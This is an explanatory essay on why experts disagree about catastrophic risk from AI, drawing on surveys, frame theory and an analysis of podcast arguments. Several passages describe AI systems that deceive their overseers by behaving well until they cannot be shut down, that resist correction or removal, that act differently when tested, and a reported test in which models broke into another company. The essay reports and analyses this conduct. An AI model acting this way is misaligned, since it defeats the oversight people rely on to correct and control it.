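# Disagreement over catastrophic risk from advanced AI: why it persists and how it can be managed

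## The dispute and the positions in it

The dispute over catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether future AI systems could kill a large share of humanity or permanently deprive it of control over its future, and how likely that is. Computer scientists, philosophers, company executives and, since the summer of 2026, many politicians take part in it. Some put the probability of such a catastrophe this century far below 1% and others put it close to 100%, often after reading the same arguments. People in the field informally call such an estimate a person's "p(doom)", where p stands for probability.

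The best-known version of the question comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It asks them for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Disempowerment here means that people survive but no longer decide anything that matters and cannot regain that power. The question sets no deadline. It also combines the two outcomes, so readers can't tell how much of a 10% answer refers to extinction.

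### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction means that every human dies. Existential catastrophe is a broader term that covers extinction, any other collapse from which humanity never recovers, and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Catastrophe on its own means harm to a large share of humanity or civilization, from which humanity may recover. A plague that killed one person in ten would be a catastrophe, but very probably not an existential one.

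Researchers define catastrophe very differently. In late spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and practised forecasters, asked about an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or about 830 million people, according to a Bloomberg analysis carried by the Greek site Insider.gr. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey over several rounds and can see others' answers between rounds. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a loss that one bad hurricane can cause. "A 10% chance of AI catastrophe" would be a fair headline for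 both this result and a 10% estimate of extinction, though they describe outcomes of very different severity.

### How AI might cause a catastrophe

The simplest route is misuse. A person or group sets out to do harm and AI supplies the skill they lack, for instance by helping them design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Nothing has to go wrong with the AI system, which does what its user wants.

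The worry about loss of control is that an AI system could pursue something its developers did not intend and be capable enough to prevent people from correcting it or switching it off. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it repeatedly until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so what it ends up pursuing may differ from what they had in mind. Alignment is the task of making the two match. With a weak system, a mismatch is a nuisance, because people notice it and can step in. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* describes the "treacherous turn", an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have both written about. It holds that a capable, misaligned system would have good reason to behave well for as long as humans could still shut it down. If that is right,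 good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety.

In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Scripps News asked both sides how software could kill people. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, could easily imagine a much smarter successor to today's systems tricking a human into making and releasing a virus, since laboratory workers already ask AI which experiments to run. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, compared making a virus to building Lego without instructions, because sequence, temperature and order must all be right and a single mistake ruins the result. The two are partly arguing about different systems, since Xing's objection concerns how hard making a virus is today, while Larsen's scenario assumes a system far better at such work than anyone now alive.

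The third route is a gradual loss of human influence. Companies, armies and governments hand over one decision after another because AI makes them faster or more cheaply, and anyone who holds back loses to a competitor who does not. David Krueger, who heads the nonprofit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times that with each part of the economy AI takes over, "we are handing over more and more power to it" (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). No machine has to rebel for this to happen, and there may be no single day on which disaster strikes. People might eventually depend on systems they can neither understand nor do without.

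People can worry about one of these routes without worrying about the others, so a researcher who dismisses rogue AI as science fiction can still think catastrophe fairly likely. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a small survey by the news site Cybernews, which asked 103 AI researchers in early October 2026 to name the main danger. Malicious use within the next ten years was chosen by 37.9%, and structural effects such as concentrated power and weakened institutions by 28.2%. Fewer chose misaligned systems.

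### The positions

The most pessimistic people in the dispute think disaster is nearly certain if AI development continues. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, according to Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that making a system capable and making it want the right things are separate problems, and that current techniques come nowhere near solving the second. They expect developers to get the system's goal slightly wrong and to be unable to correct how it pursues that goal. As the system becomes more capable, they argue, the gap between what it pursues and what its developers intended will widen until it is fatal. They want a global treaty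 that shuts down such development.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI, hold that the risk is serious but do not call catastrophe the likely outcome. Hinton has spoken of a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) discusses this estimate, and three of the five experts in the article said that AI poses no existential risk. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, Hinton told the BBC in 2026 that a 10% chance, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable. His stated reason is that AI could do great damage without acting in the physical world, because it could cause chaos just by talking to people and could design viruses. He and Bengio argue that governments should be ready to license the most advanced development and to order pauses,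 because a few companies are racing to build systems whose abilities they cannot reliably predict, and none can slow down alone.

Yann LeCun, the third computer scientist who shared that award, puts the probability at effectively zero. He has long argued publicly that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence, so engineers can build capable systems that lack it. Harry Law of the Cosmos Institute is similarly optimistic for a different reason. He argues that today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and that to predict a passage in which someone is praised or blamed, a model has to represent what people praise and blame. Training then selects among values that are already there. In his view, the fear of a machine with a badly specified goal applies to a kind of AI that researchers imagined in the 2010s but mostly did not build. Yudkowsky would question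 whether a system that can represent human values will also act on them.

Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI action plan, and the economist Tyler Cowen also count as sceptics. They accept that AI carries real risks, but they think nobody can foresee how it will develop over even a few years, and that detailed doom scenarios require knowledge that no one has. They think society should respond to specific harms as they appear, through courts, standards bodies and disclosure rules.

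Some critics think the framing is mistaken. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that claims of coming extinction cannot be proved or disproved, and she likens such arguments to religious ones. Others object that the subject draws attention away from harms AI already causes, a complaint at the root of the long quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety. Because these critics reject the question of how likely catastrophe is, it would be wrong to record their answer as "0%".

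"The concerned" here means people who think there is a serious probability that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and "the sceptics" means people who think this is very unlikely. These labels are a convenience, and Field's survey of 111 AI experts shows how loosely they fit. Answers tended to cluster around two views of AI, as a tool that people control or as an agent that they might not control. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

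### How far apart researchers are

AI Impacts ran the most recent large survey, its fourth, in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian outlet Portfolio reports the main findings in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people invited by mistake. The median answer to the question about extinction or disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3% because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

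The spread of estimates matters more here than the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of researchers in the same survey answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, with some answers as high as 100%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a similar spread in the previous round. Kauk finds that estimates from the 1,321 people who answered this question in 2023 ran from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. In forecasting tournaments, too, the estimates of specialists and proven generalist forecasters differ by roughly a factor of ten.

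People also disagree about how far to trust these figures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* attacked the 2023 round, and Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method. Nine in ten of the people surveyed did not reply, so those who did may well differ from the rest, though nobody can tell from the numbers in which direction this skews the results. Grace's team thinks that researchers at the leading companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it drew its list. The respondents also answered before any of the events of 2026. In the Cybernews survey, which came after those events, just over four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century. That gives no sign of a surge in alarm, but the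 survey had only 103 respondents and used different wording, so it could easily have missed one.

Individual estimates are even harder to compare, because people tend to have different events and periods in mind. The table lists some of them alongside the survey's median. The three from people who work or have worked at AI companies come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

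| Who | Event | Period or condition | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | existential catastrophe | none stated | 99% | Field |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | extinction | three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70%, at second hand | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | extinction | none stated | about 50% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
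| Geoffrey Hinton | extinction | three decades | 10–20% | Snoswell and colleagues |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | extinction | one decade | above 10% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Median AI researcher, December 2024 | extinction or disempowerment | none stated | 10% | Portfolio |
| Yann LeCun | existential catastrophe | none stated | effectively zero | Field |

Williams's condition matters because someone who expects governments to step in can give a low overall figure and still think the technology very dangerous if left alone. Some of the differences between the rows arise this way, and they would shrink if everyone answered the same carefully worded question. But respondents to the AI Impacts surveys did all answer the same question, and their answers still span the whole scale.

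AI systems give similar estimates of the risk, which can mislead people who ask them. When Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026, the median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published expert polls, and warns that they may suggest a consensus that does not exist among humans.

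### From a specialist question to a public one

In May 2023 many leading AI scientists, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Bloomberg, the "doomers" seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, while attention went to AI's possible economic effects. Then, in late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test, and other developers soon reported similar incidents. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows 24.1 million views on that post. Senator Bernie Sanders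 and Representative Greg Casar had just proposed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, as Common Dreams reports in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and the Trump administration refused. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) counts five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Those polls measure unease about speed, which some respondents may feel because they fear for their jobs, without having any view on extinction.

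Over the same years AI changed a great deal. The Los Angeles Times describes systems that solve mathematical problems open for decades and help scientists design new viruses. In 2022, AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. By the end of 2024 they had brought that date forward to 2042. Their median estimate of the probability of the worst outcomes doubled between the last two rounds. Some people who were already worried have become more so. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

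The two ends of the range remain far apart. A quarter of the researchers surveyed in late 2024 still answered 1% or less, and others still answered 100%. In September 2026, when the break-in at Hugging Face was widely reported, Soares told Scripps News that the death of everyone on Earth was the most likely outcome. In the same article, Khlaaf said that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. If the two sides disagreed only about what AI systems can do, four years of watching those systems improve should have brought them closer together.

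## What makes a controversy intractable

In *Frame-reflective policy discourse* (1991), the social scientists Martin Rein and Donald Schön described policy controversies that go on for years, barely respond to evidence and seldom reach a final settlement, such as those over nuclear arms, welfare and the status of women. An election or a bargain may quiet such a controversy for a time, or circumstances may change so much that people forget it, but it tends to come back in another form. An intractable controversy, in this sense, is a dispute that persists despite evidence and argument because the parties differ on what would count as settling it.

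### Disagreements, controversies and frames

In *Frame Reflection* (1994), their fullest account of the subject, Schön and Rein distinguish policy disagreements from policy controversies. In a disagreement, the parties see the same problem and would accept the same facts as settling it. Two officials who dispute whether a bypass will shorten journeys, for example, can look at similar towns, or open the road and measure journey times. In a controversy, the parties see different problems, so a fact that looks decisive to one side seems irrelevant to the other. They also disagree, as Rein and Schön put it, about the nature of their disagreements.

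The parties have different frames, the underlying pictures of a problem that determine which facts seem relevant and what they mean. Braun's *Between representation and narration* quotes Schön and Rein's definition of frames as "underlying structures of belief, perception, and appreciation". Someone facing a confusing situation picks out and names a few of its features and ignores the rest. The names imply comparisons. The person then arranges the named features into a story about what has gone wrong, which implies what ought to be done. Schön's best-known example is a run-down neighbourhood. A planner who calls it blighted has compared it to something diseased, which makes removal seem the natural response. A planner who calls the same streets a community notices the ties between neighbours, which demolition would destroy. Neither planner has said anything false, and each has reached a policy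 with almost no argument for it.

Because facts and values are bundled in this way, the usual advice to settle the facts before arguing about values often fails. *Building Bridges Across Frames?*, by Scholten and van Nispen, describes an example from the Netherlands. In the early 2000s, the Dutch parliament set up a committee to find out why the country's policy on integrating immigrants had failed. The committee commissioned a research institute to review the existing studies, and the institute found that the policy had gone fairly well, especially in education and work. The committee agreed that integration had largely succeeded, but credited the people involved rather than the policy. Leading politicians rejected the finding, and they didn't need to dispute the figures on jobs and schools to do so. By then they thought of integration as a matter of culture and shared values, about which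 the committee had said little. Critics also complained that the institute's experts had helped to make the policy they were judging. Scholten and van Nispen blame the committee for working inside one frame without examining it. They may be right, but parties that had already denounced the policy as a failure also had a political reason to dislike a report of success.

Schön and Rein's remedy is frame reflection. People usually don't notice their frames, so they first have to put them into words. According to Scholten and van Nispen, they must then be willing to check whether the frame is coherent and fits new evidence, and to look at the problem from the other side's position. In *Primary and secondary reframing*, Rein later called the result "primary reframing" and described it as an open process of argument in which participants reconsider how they first saw the issue. He and Schön thought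 people who have to design and run a programme together could sometimes do this when people debating in the abstract could not.

Critics of the theory have two good points. The first is that people often choose a frame because it helps them win, and it is naive to ask someone to reflect on a slogan they picked on purpose. *Approaches to policy framing* (Dodge and Metze, 2024) reviewed 68 journal articles on the subject and put 33 in categories that treat framing as a contest between advocates. However, Bauer and Bogner (2020), in *Let's (not) talk about synthetic biology*, think that opponents in technology disputes mostly do not choose their frames deliberately. The second point is that "frame" is loosely defined. If a researcher infers a difference in frames from the fact that two people still disagree, the frames cannot also explain the disagreement. According to Laetus in Praesens' *Challenges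 to Comprehension Implied by the Logo*, Schön himself apparently held that a person sufficiently attached to a frame can accommodate any evidence. A fair test would be to ask people beforehand what evidence would change their minds, and then see what they do when it arrives.

### Deep disagreement, wicked problems and intractable conflict

Several other ideas resemble Schön and Rein's, and writers often use them interchangeably, though each has its own criterion.

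In a deep disagreement, the parties lack shared standards for judging reasons. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Fogelin's 1985 article *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*. Almagro (2024), in *Deep disagreement and deep conflict*, gives the example of two people arguing about whether a vaccine is safe. One relies on systematic scientific evidence and the other on natural medicine and the experience of friends, and they soon find themselves arguing about what counts as evidence instead. Almagro regards this shift from the issue to the standard for settling it as the mark of a deep disagreement. Persistence alone does not make a disagreement deep, since ordinary disagreements can persist too. Neither does a difference in framing. Two economists may share every statistical standard, yet one may see unemployment benefit as a safety net and the other as a trap.

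In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced the idea of a wicked problem and listed ten characteristics. Such a problem has no definitive formulation and no clear point at which the work is finished. Solutions are better or worse rather than correct, and they cannot be tested conclusively. Every attempt has lasting effects, because planners cannot experiment on a city and then undo the changes. These characteristics belong to the problem rather than the people involved, so even a single planner with no opponents could face a wicked problem.

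Research on intractable conflict starts from the hostility between the parties. Peter Coleman, a psychologist at Columbia University, compares such a conflict to a valley that a ball keeps rolling back into. Suspicion, selective memory and retaliation reinforce one another, so the conflict can continue after the original grievance no longer matters. Guy and Heidi Burgess, who directed a research centre on conflict at the University of Colorado, distinguish the core of a conflict from the misunderstandings, procedural quarrels and escalation that build up around it. They think people can do a lot about these added problems even when the core won't change. *Frame Changes and the Management of Intractable Conflicts* describes a case from Chattanooga, where residents opposed plans meant to reduce hazardous air emissions. The residents saw the officials as callous and manipulative, and the officials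 saw the residents as irrational. Because of this, the two sides never met and had little chance to find out whether they were wrong about each other.

Almagro uses the term "deep conflict" for something close to this, where people are ready to reject whatever the other side says because the other side says it. He argues that many political arguments remain unresolved for this reason and that philosophers have wrongly blamed differences in standards of evidence. If he is right, teaching people how to assess evidence would be the wrong way to address most of these arguments.

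### Whether reasons can settle a deep disagreement

Fogelin thought that no rational procedure can resolve a deep disagreement. *Deep Disagreements* reconstructs the argument in three steps.

1. An argument can succeed only if the people arguing share a background of beliefs, values and ways of settling questions.
2. In a deep disagreement they have no such background.
3. Therefore argument cannot succeed in a deep disagreement.

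Some people go on to conclude that if the matter is urgent and argument is useless, one should use other means, which in practice tends to mean propaganda or force. Fogelin recommended neither. He quoted Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that persuasion comes at the end of reasons, and said little about what persuasion would involve.

Opponents of step 2 say that the situation it describes cannot arise. Suppose one person says that birds fly and another says they don't, but the two share no idea of what a bird is, what flying is or whom to ask. They are talking about different things, so they aren't contradicting each other. People who do contradict each other must therefore have a good deal in common. This seems correct, but it doesn't show that the situation cannot arise, because two people may understand each other perfectly and still share no test for settling their disagreement. Davson-Galle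 (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, suggests that an unresolvable disagreement need not involve whole systems of belief and can concern a single proposition. In that case, the two sides might agree about much else but share nothing that would help them settle that proposition.

Step 1 is the weaker premise. Almagro points out that scientists have often worked with competing standards of evidence and have sometimes come to agree on one. A person can also slowly win an argument about standards, and the losing side may sharpen its own standards in the process. On this view, argument can produce common ground. Richard Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, likewise argues that disagreements about fundamental principles can be resolved rationally. He thinks people can do this by suspending judgement, if that is what the arguments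 warrant, even though neither side has persuaded the other.

Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, notes that some readers take Fogelin to say that framework principles by their nature rule out rational argument, while others take him to say only that the parties happen to lack common ground. Only on the second reading could the parties try to build that common ground. Fogelin's wording also leaves room for degrees. Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal logic*, quotes him as saying that argument becomes impossible "to the extent that the argumentative context becomes less normal". Read that way, he is claiming that the fewer standards people share, the less an argument between them can achieve. This claim is plausible and rather modest, and the replies to Fogelin don't refute it.

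There is also a practical reason to be cautious about calling a disagreement deep. Nobody has a reliable way to tell a deep disagreement from a merely difficult one. Continuing to argue in a hopeless case wastes time, but someone who gives up on a disagreement that argument could have settled loses a chance to be corrected, and may start manipulating people who would have listened.

### Resolving, managing and suppressing a dispute

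Resolving a dispute means ending the disagreement itself, so that the parties give the same answer for reasons they accept and would keep giving it without pressure.

Managing a dispute means limiting its damage and enabling joint decisions while people continue to disagree. It succeeds when decisions get made, those who lose accept them as legitimate, and hostility does not grow. Part of this is what political scientists call meta-consensus, in which every party understands the others' frames and accepts them as ones a reasonable person might hold. Johansson (2023), in *Managing Intractable Natural Resource Conflicts*, looked for it in a long fight over a proposed iron mine at Kallak in northern Sweden. He followed 15 organizations, including two reindeer-herding communities and the mining company, from 2015 to the beginning of 2021. Their views moved further apart during those years of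 consultations and citizens' dialogues. Johansson nevertheless found that meta-consensus was achievable where the talks were neutral and everyone had an equal part in them. The talks within the official permit process did not meet these conditions and did not produce meta-consensus. This is one case, and four of the organizations had changed their representative by the second round of interviews, which may account for some of the change he recorded.

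Suppressing a dispute means stopping one side from pressing its view. The only measure of success is whether the dispute goes quiet, which can look like resolution from outside. *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* (Lyreskog, Wilkinson et al., 2025) notes that banning or stigmatizing speakers may only push a disagreement out of public view, and that a law, even one passed democratically, often leaves the underlying disagreement unchanged. But a law manages the dispute rather than suppressing it if the losing side had a fair hearing and remains free to campaign for repeal.

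Schön and Rein knew that most disputants do not reflect on their frames. Hoffmann (2021), in *Consensus Building and Its Epistemic Conditions*, lists three alternatives they mention. The parties can carry on or escalate, market their position, or negotiate a compromise. A compromise can be a good outcome for people who have to decide something soon. Demanding full agreement may even do harm, since some scholars think that the pursuit of consensus favours the frames of powerful groups, as Johansson reports.

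### Ozone and nuclear power

The dispute over the ozone layer largely ended. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers contested this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 research aircraft found high levels of reactive chlorine in the air where ozone was disappearing. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that September and later strengthened it. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making the chemicals. Every United Nations member has since joined the treaty.

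By Schön and Rein's criterion, the ozone dispute was a policy disagreement, though a bitter one. Manufacturers said the theory was unproven, which implied that proof would matter, and both sides accepted measurements of ozone and chlorine as proof. People could state the problem in a sentence and check whether a remedy was working. But the evidence did not settle the dispute alone. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had fully explained the losses over Antarctica, and companies found it easier to concede once they could expect to sell substitutes.

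The controversy over nuclear power, by contrast, has persisted. The first commercial reactors opened in the 1950s, and there are now decades of operating records and three famous accidents to study, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Supporters took the small release of radiation at Three Mile Island as evidence that containment works, while opponents took the accident as evidence that supposedly remote failures happen. Even the number of deaths from Chernobyl is still disputed. A group of UN agencies estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die of it, while estimates that include the rest of Europe run into the tens of thousands. The estimates differ because they count different populations and make different assumptions about very small doses, whose effects are too slight to detect among ordinary cancers. The German and French governments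 had access to the same studies, but Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France gets around two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants.

The parties have never agreed on what kind of problem nuclear power is. Some worry about accidents, others about waste, weapons, cost or the concentration of power in large utilities. Concern about climate change later added another way to see the problem, and some environmentalists changed sides. The disagreement isn't very deep in Fogelin's sense, because engineers on both sides use the same physics and much the same statistics. Evidently, a controversy can last for generations among people who reason in similar ways. Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, has argued that more research can make such disputes worse.

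### How far AI risk fits

*AI under great uncertainty* treats framing as important for AI policy because uncertainty arises from competing interpretations as well as from missing information. Schön and Rein's criterion fits part of the dispute over catastrophic risk. Some people see AI as a tool and others as a potential agent, and each view makes different facts stand out. Heidy Khlaaf and others reject the question of how likely extinction is, so they and the people asking it disagree about what the dispute is about. The criterion fits the disagreement between Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun less well, because they give opposite answers to what is recognizably one question. Bauer and Bogner found a similar pattern at ten public and expert events on synthetic biology, where people who called its risks controllable and people who called them uncontrollable were working within a single frame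 of risk and control. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey also doubled between its last two rounds. This is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind, because different people may have replied, but it does not look like complete deadlock.

The dispute is only partly a deep disagreement. Both sides run experiments on AI systems and cite each other's results, and both would be alarmed by a system that copied itself to outside computers and resisted removal. But they differ on a few standards. Khlaaf demands falsifiable claims, while Nate Soares is willing to reach a confident conclusion about an unprecedented event by reasoning from how AI systems are trained. Davson-Galle's suggestion that one proposition can be enough to make a disagreement deep seems apt here. An example is the claim that a system's good behaviour in tests is evidence that it is safe. Anyone who expects a treacherous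 turn will discount such tests, however many the system passes, so the sceptics can't offer the evidence they would themselves find most persuasive.

The evidence that disagreement over AI risk has become an intractable conflict is mixed. Advocates of AI ethics and AI safety have quarrelled for years in ways that fit Coleman's description of such conflicts, and elected politicians have begun to take sides. But the answers to Field's survey showed that the views of the concerned and the sceptics still overlap, which would be unusual in an intractable conflict.

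AI risk looks most like a wicked problem. Misuse, loss of control and a gradual surrender of human influence call for different remedies, and a measure against one may worsen another. For instance, if governments restrict the most capable systems to a few licensed companies, they make misuse harder but concentrate power. Rittel and Webber observed that planners cannot learn by trial and error, which is literally true of extinction. Many of the technical questions are quite tame, though. Researchers can find out whether a given model helps a novice make a virus, or whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

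Unlike disputes such as the one over abortion, the dispute over AI risk also involves questions that events will answer, even though no argument can answer them now. Lyreskog and colleagues note that factual claims about the future may be practically impossible to settle, but a forecast with a date can be checked once that date passes. How much people will learn depends on what they predicted. If the century ends without a catastrophe, someone who had put the risk at 99% will have given that outcome a probability of 1%, and someone who had put it near zero will have given it almost 100%. The result would favour the second person over the first by about 100 to 1, but over someone who had said 10% by only about 1.1 to 1. It would therefore be strong evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts and very weak evidence against Hinton's.

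Forecasts over shorter periods can be tested sooner, provided that their conditions hold. Three uneventful years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown would count against Marcus Williams's reported 70% forecast by more than three to one. If governments intervene, nobody will learn whether he was right, and both sides will be able to claim the outcome as support.

Johansson describes a theory that events can unsettle frames directly, because people begin to reflect when a situation stops matching their expectations. The break-in at Hugging Face might have had that effect. Soares and Khlaaf kept to their usual arguments afterwards, but both are committed advocates, and thousands of less committed researchers may have reacted differently. And governments have to decide about licences and pauses before most of the dated forecasts can be checked.

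## Disagreement over facts, forecasts and causes

Two people who give very different probabilities for an AI catastrophe must also disagree about something more specific. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025), a paper by three management scholars, tries to identify what that is. It treats an opinion as the end of a chain of reasoning in which each step is one of five types of premise: factual, forecast, causal, definitional or evaluative.

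### Five types of premise

A factual premise describes how things are or were, such as that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A forecast describes what will happen, such as that machines will do every task better than people by 2042. A causal premise links a cause to an effect, such as that training a system on human writing gives it human values, or that competition makes companies cut corners. A definitional premise defines what a word covers, such as whether "catastrophe" includes a permanent loss of human control in which nobody dies. An evaluative premise is a judgment that something is good or bad, such as that no medical benefit could justify a 1% chance of extinction.

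Different methods narrow different kinds of disagreement. People can settle most disputed facts by measuring something or looking it up. Truong and colleagues expect disagreements over forecasts to shrink as evidence accumulates, and disagreements over causes to shrink through research and critical tests. To find out whether a training method makes a model more honest, researchers can train two copies differently and compare them. But the AI systems people fear do not exist yet, so researchers have to experiment on weaker ones, and whether the results carry over is itself a causal question. In disputes about definitions, each side can explain what it means by a word, and if the meanings differ, they can use two words. Where values conflict, the parties can bargain, look for an option that serves both, or defend a policy in terms of what the other side cares about.

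Forecasts and causal claims are hard to separate. Anyone who predicts that people will lose control of AI by 2040 has some idea of how that would happen, even if they don't mention it. In an earlier version of their paper, Truong and colleagues noted that forecasts about existential risk almost always rested on unstated causal and definitional premises. When two people disagree about a date, asking each of them how the event would happen is therefore often more useful than waiting to see who is right.

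### Eight years of podcast interviews

The September 2026 version covers episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Fridman interviews scientists, executives and other public figures, typically for two to three hours, so his guests have time to explain their views.

Truong and colleagues had language models do most of the work, since comparing so many arguments by hand would have taken years. The models first summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. Two of them, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, then separately extracted the guest's conclusions and premises, labelled each premise by type, and marked whether the guest had stated it or only implied it. A third model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and produced a final one. This process produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk from 364 guest appearances.

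On existential risk, the models classed 87 conclusions as optimistic and 106 as pessimistic. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, left out the 40 pairs in which both came from the same person, and put the remaining 9,182 pairs through three steps.

1. The models asked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. In 7,526 pairs the answer was no.
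2. In those pairs, they looked for premises that made incompatible claims about the same thing. They found 19,499 of these divergences and gave each a type.
3. They asked whether a divergence would disappear if the speakers settled another one. If so, it was derivative. If it depended on no other, it was a root. They found 12,761 roots, often several to a pair.

Without the third step, one disagreement could count many times. Two people who disagree about whether AI will advance gradually will probably also disagree about whether engineers will have time to correct its faults, and about much that follows.

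Raw counts of roots would still be misleading, because the speakers stated more facts than any other type of premise, so facts would be the most common root even if disagreements fell at random. The researchers therefore compared each type's share of the roots with a base rate, its share of all premises in the two chains. The table gives averages over the 7,477 pairs in which the models found at least one divergence.

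| Type of premise | Base rate | Share of roots | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | +11.5 (+6.4 to +16.9) |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | +15.0 (+11.1 to +19.0) |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |
| Definitional | 5.5% | 4.0% | −1.5 (−3.9 to +1.5) |

Causal claims and forecasts together make up about two-thirds of the roots of disagreement. Forecasts are the most contentious relative to their number. They make up more than twice their expected share of the roots, while facts make up about half of theirs.

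Truong and colleagues also grouped the causal arguments on each side. The most common pessimistic argument (14 chains from 12 speakers) is that a very capable system with the wrong goals will seek resources and protect itself to pursue them, and will push humanity aside. The most common optimistic argument (10 chains) is that progress so far has been narrow and gradual, and that general intelligence may need breakthroughs nobody has made. Six other optimistic chains use LeCun's argument that AI will lack the urge to dominate. The researchers summarize the disagreement as design versus emergence, because optimists mostly think that the makers of an AI system can anticipate what it will do, while pessimists think that it will develop abilities and faults they cannot foresee.

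### LeCun and Yampolskiy, premise by premise

One pair matches Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimates are at opposite ends of the range. LeCun concludes that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven points where the two chains diverge.

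| Subject | LeCun | Yampolskiy | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Superintelligence will emerge gradually, through slightly smarter systems | Systems will keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and meet malevolent people | Forecast | Root |
| Rogue systems | Many groups will build AI, so good systems can be set against rogue ones | An existential failure allows no second chance | Causal | Root |
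| History | Countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough | An existential failure allows no second chance | Factual | Root |
| Guardrails | Developers can add them step by step, starting with systems as smart as a cat | Permanent safety requires immensely complex software with no bugs for a century or more, which nobody has ever produced | Causal | Follows from pace |
| Obedience | Developers can build in rules such as "obey humans" | Formal proofs of safety never reach certainty, least of all for a system that modifies itself | Factual | Follows from pace |
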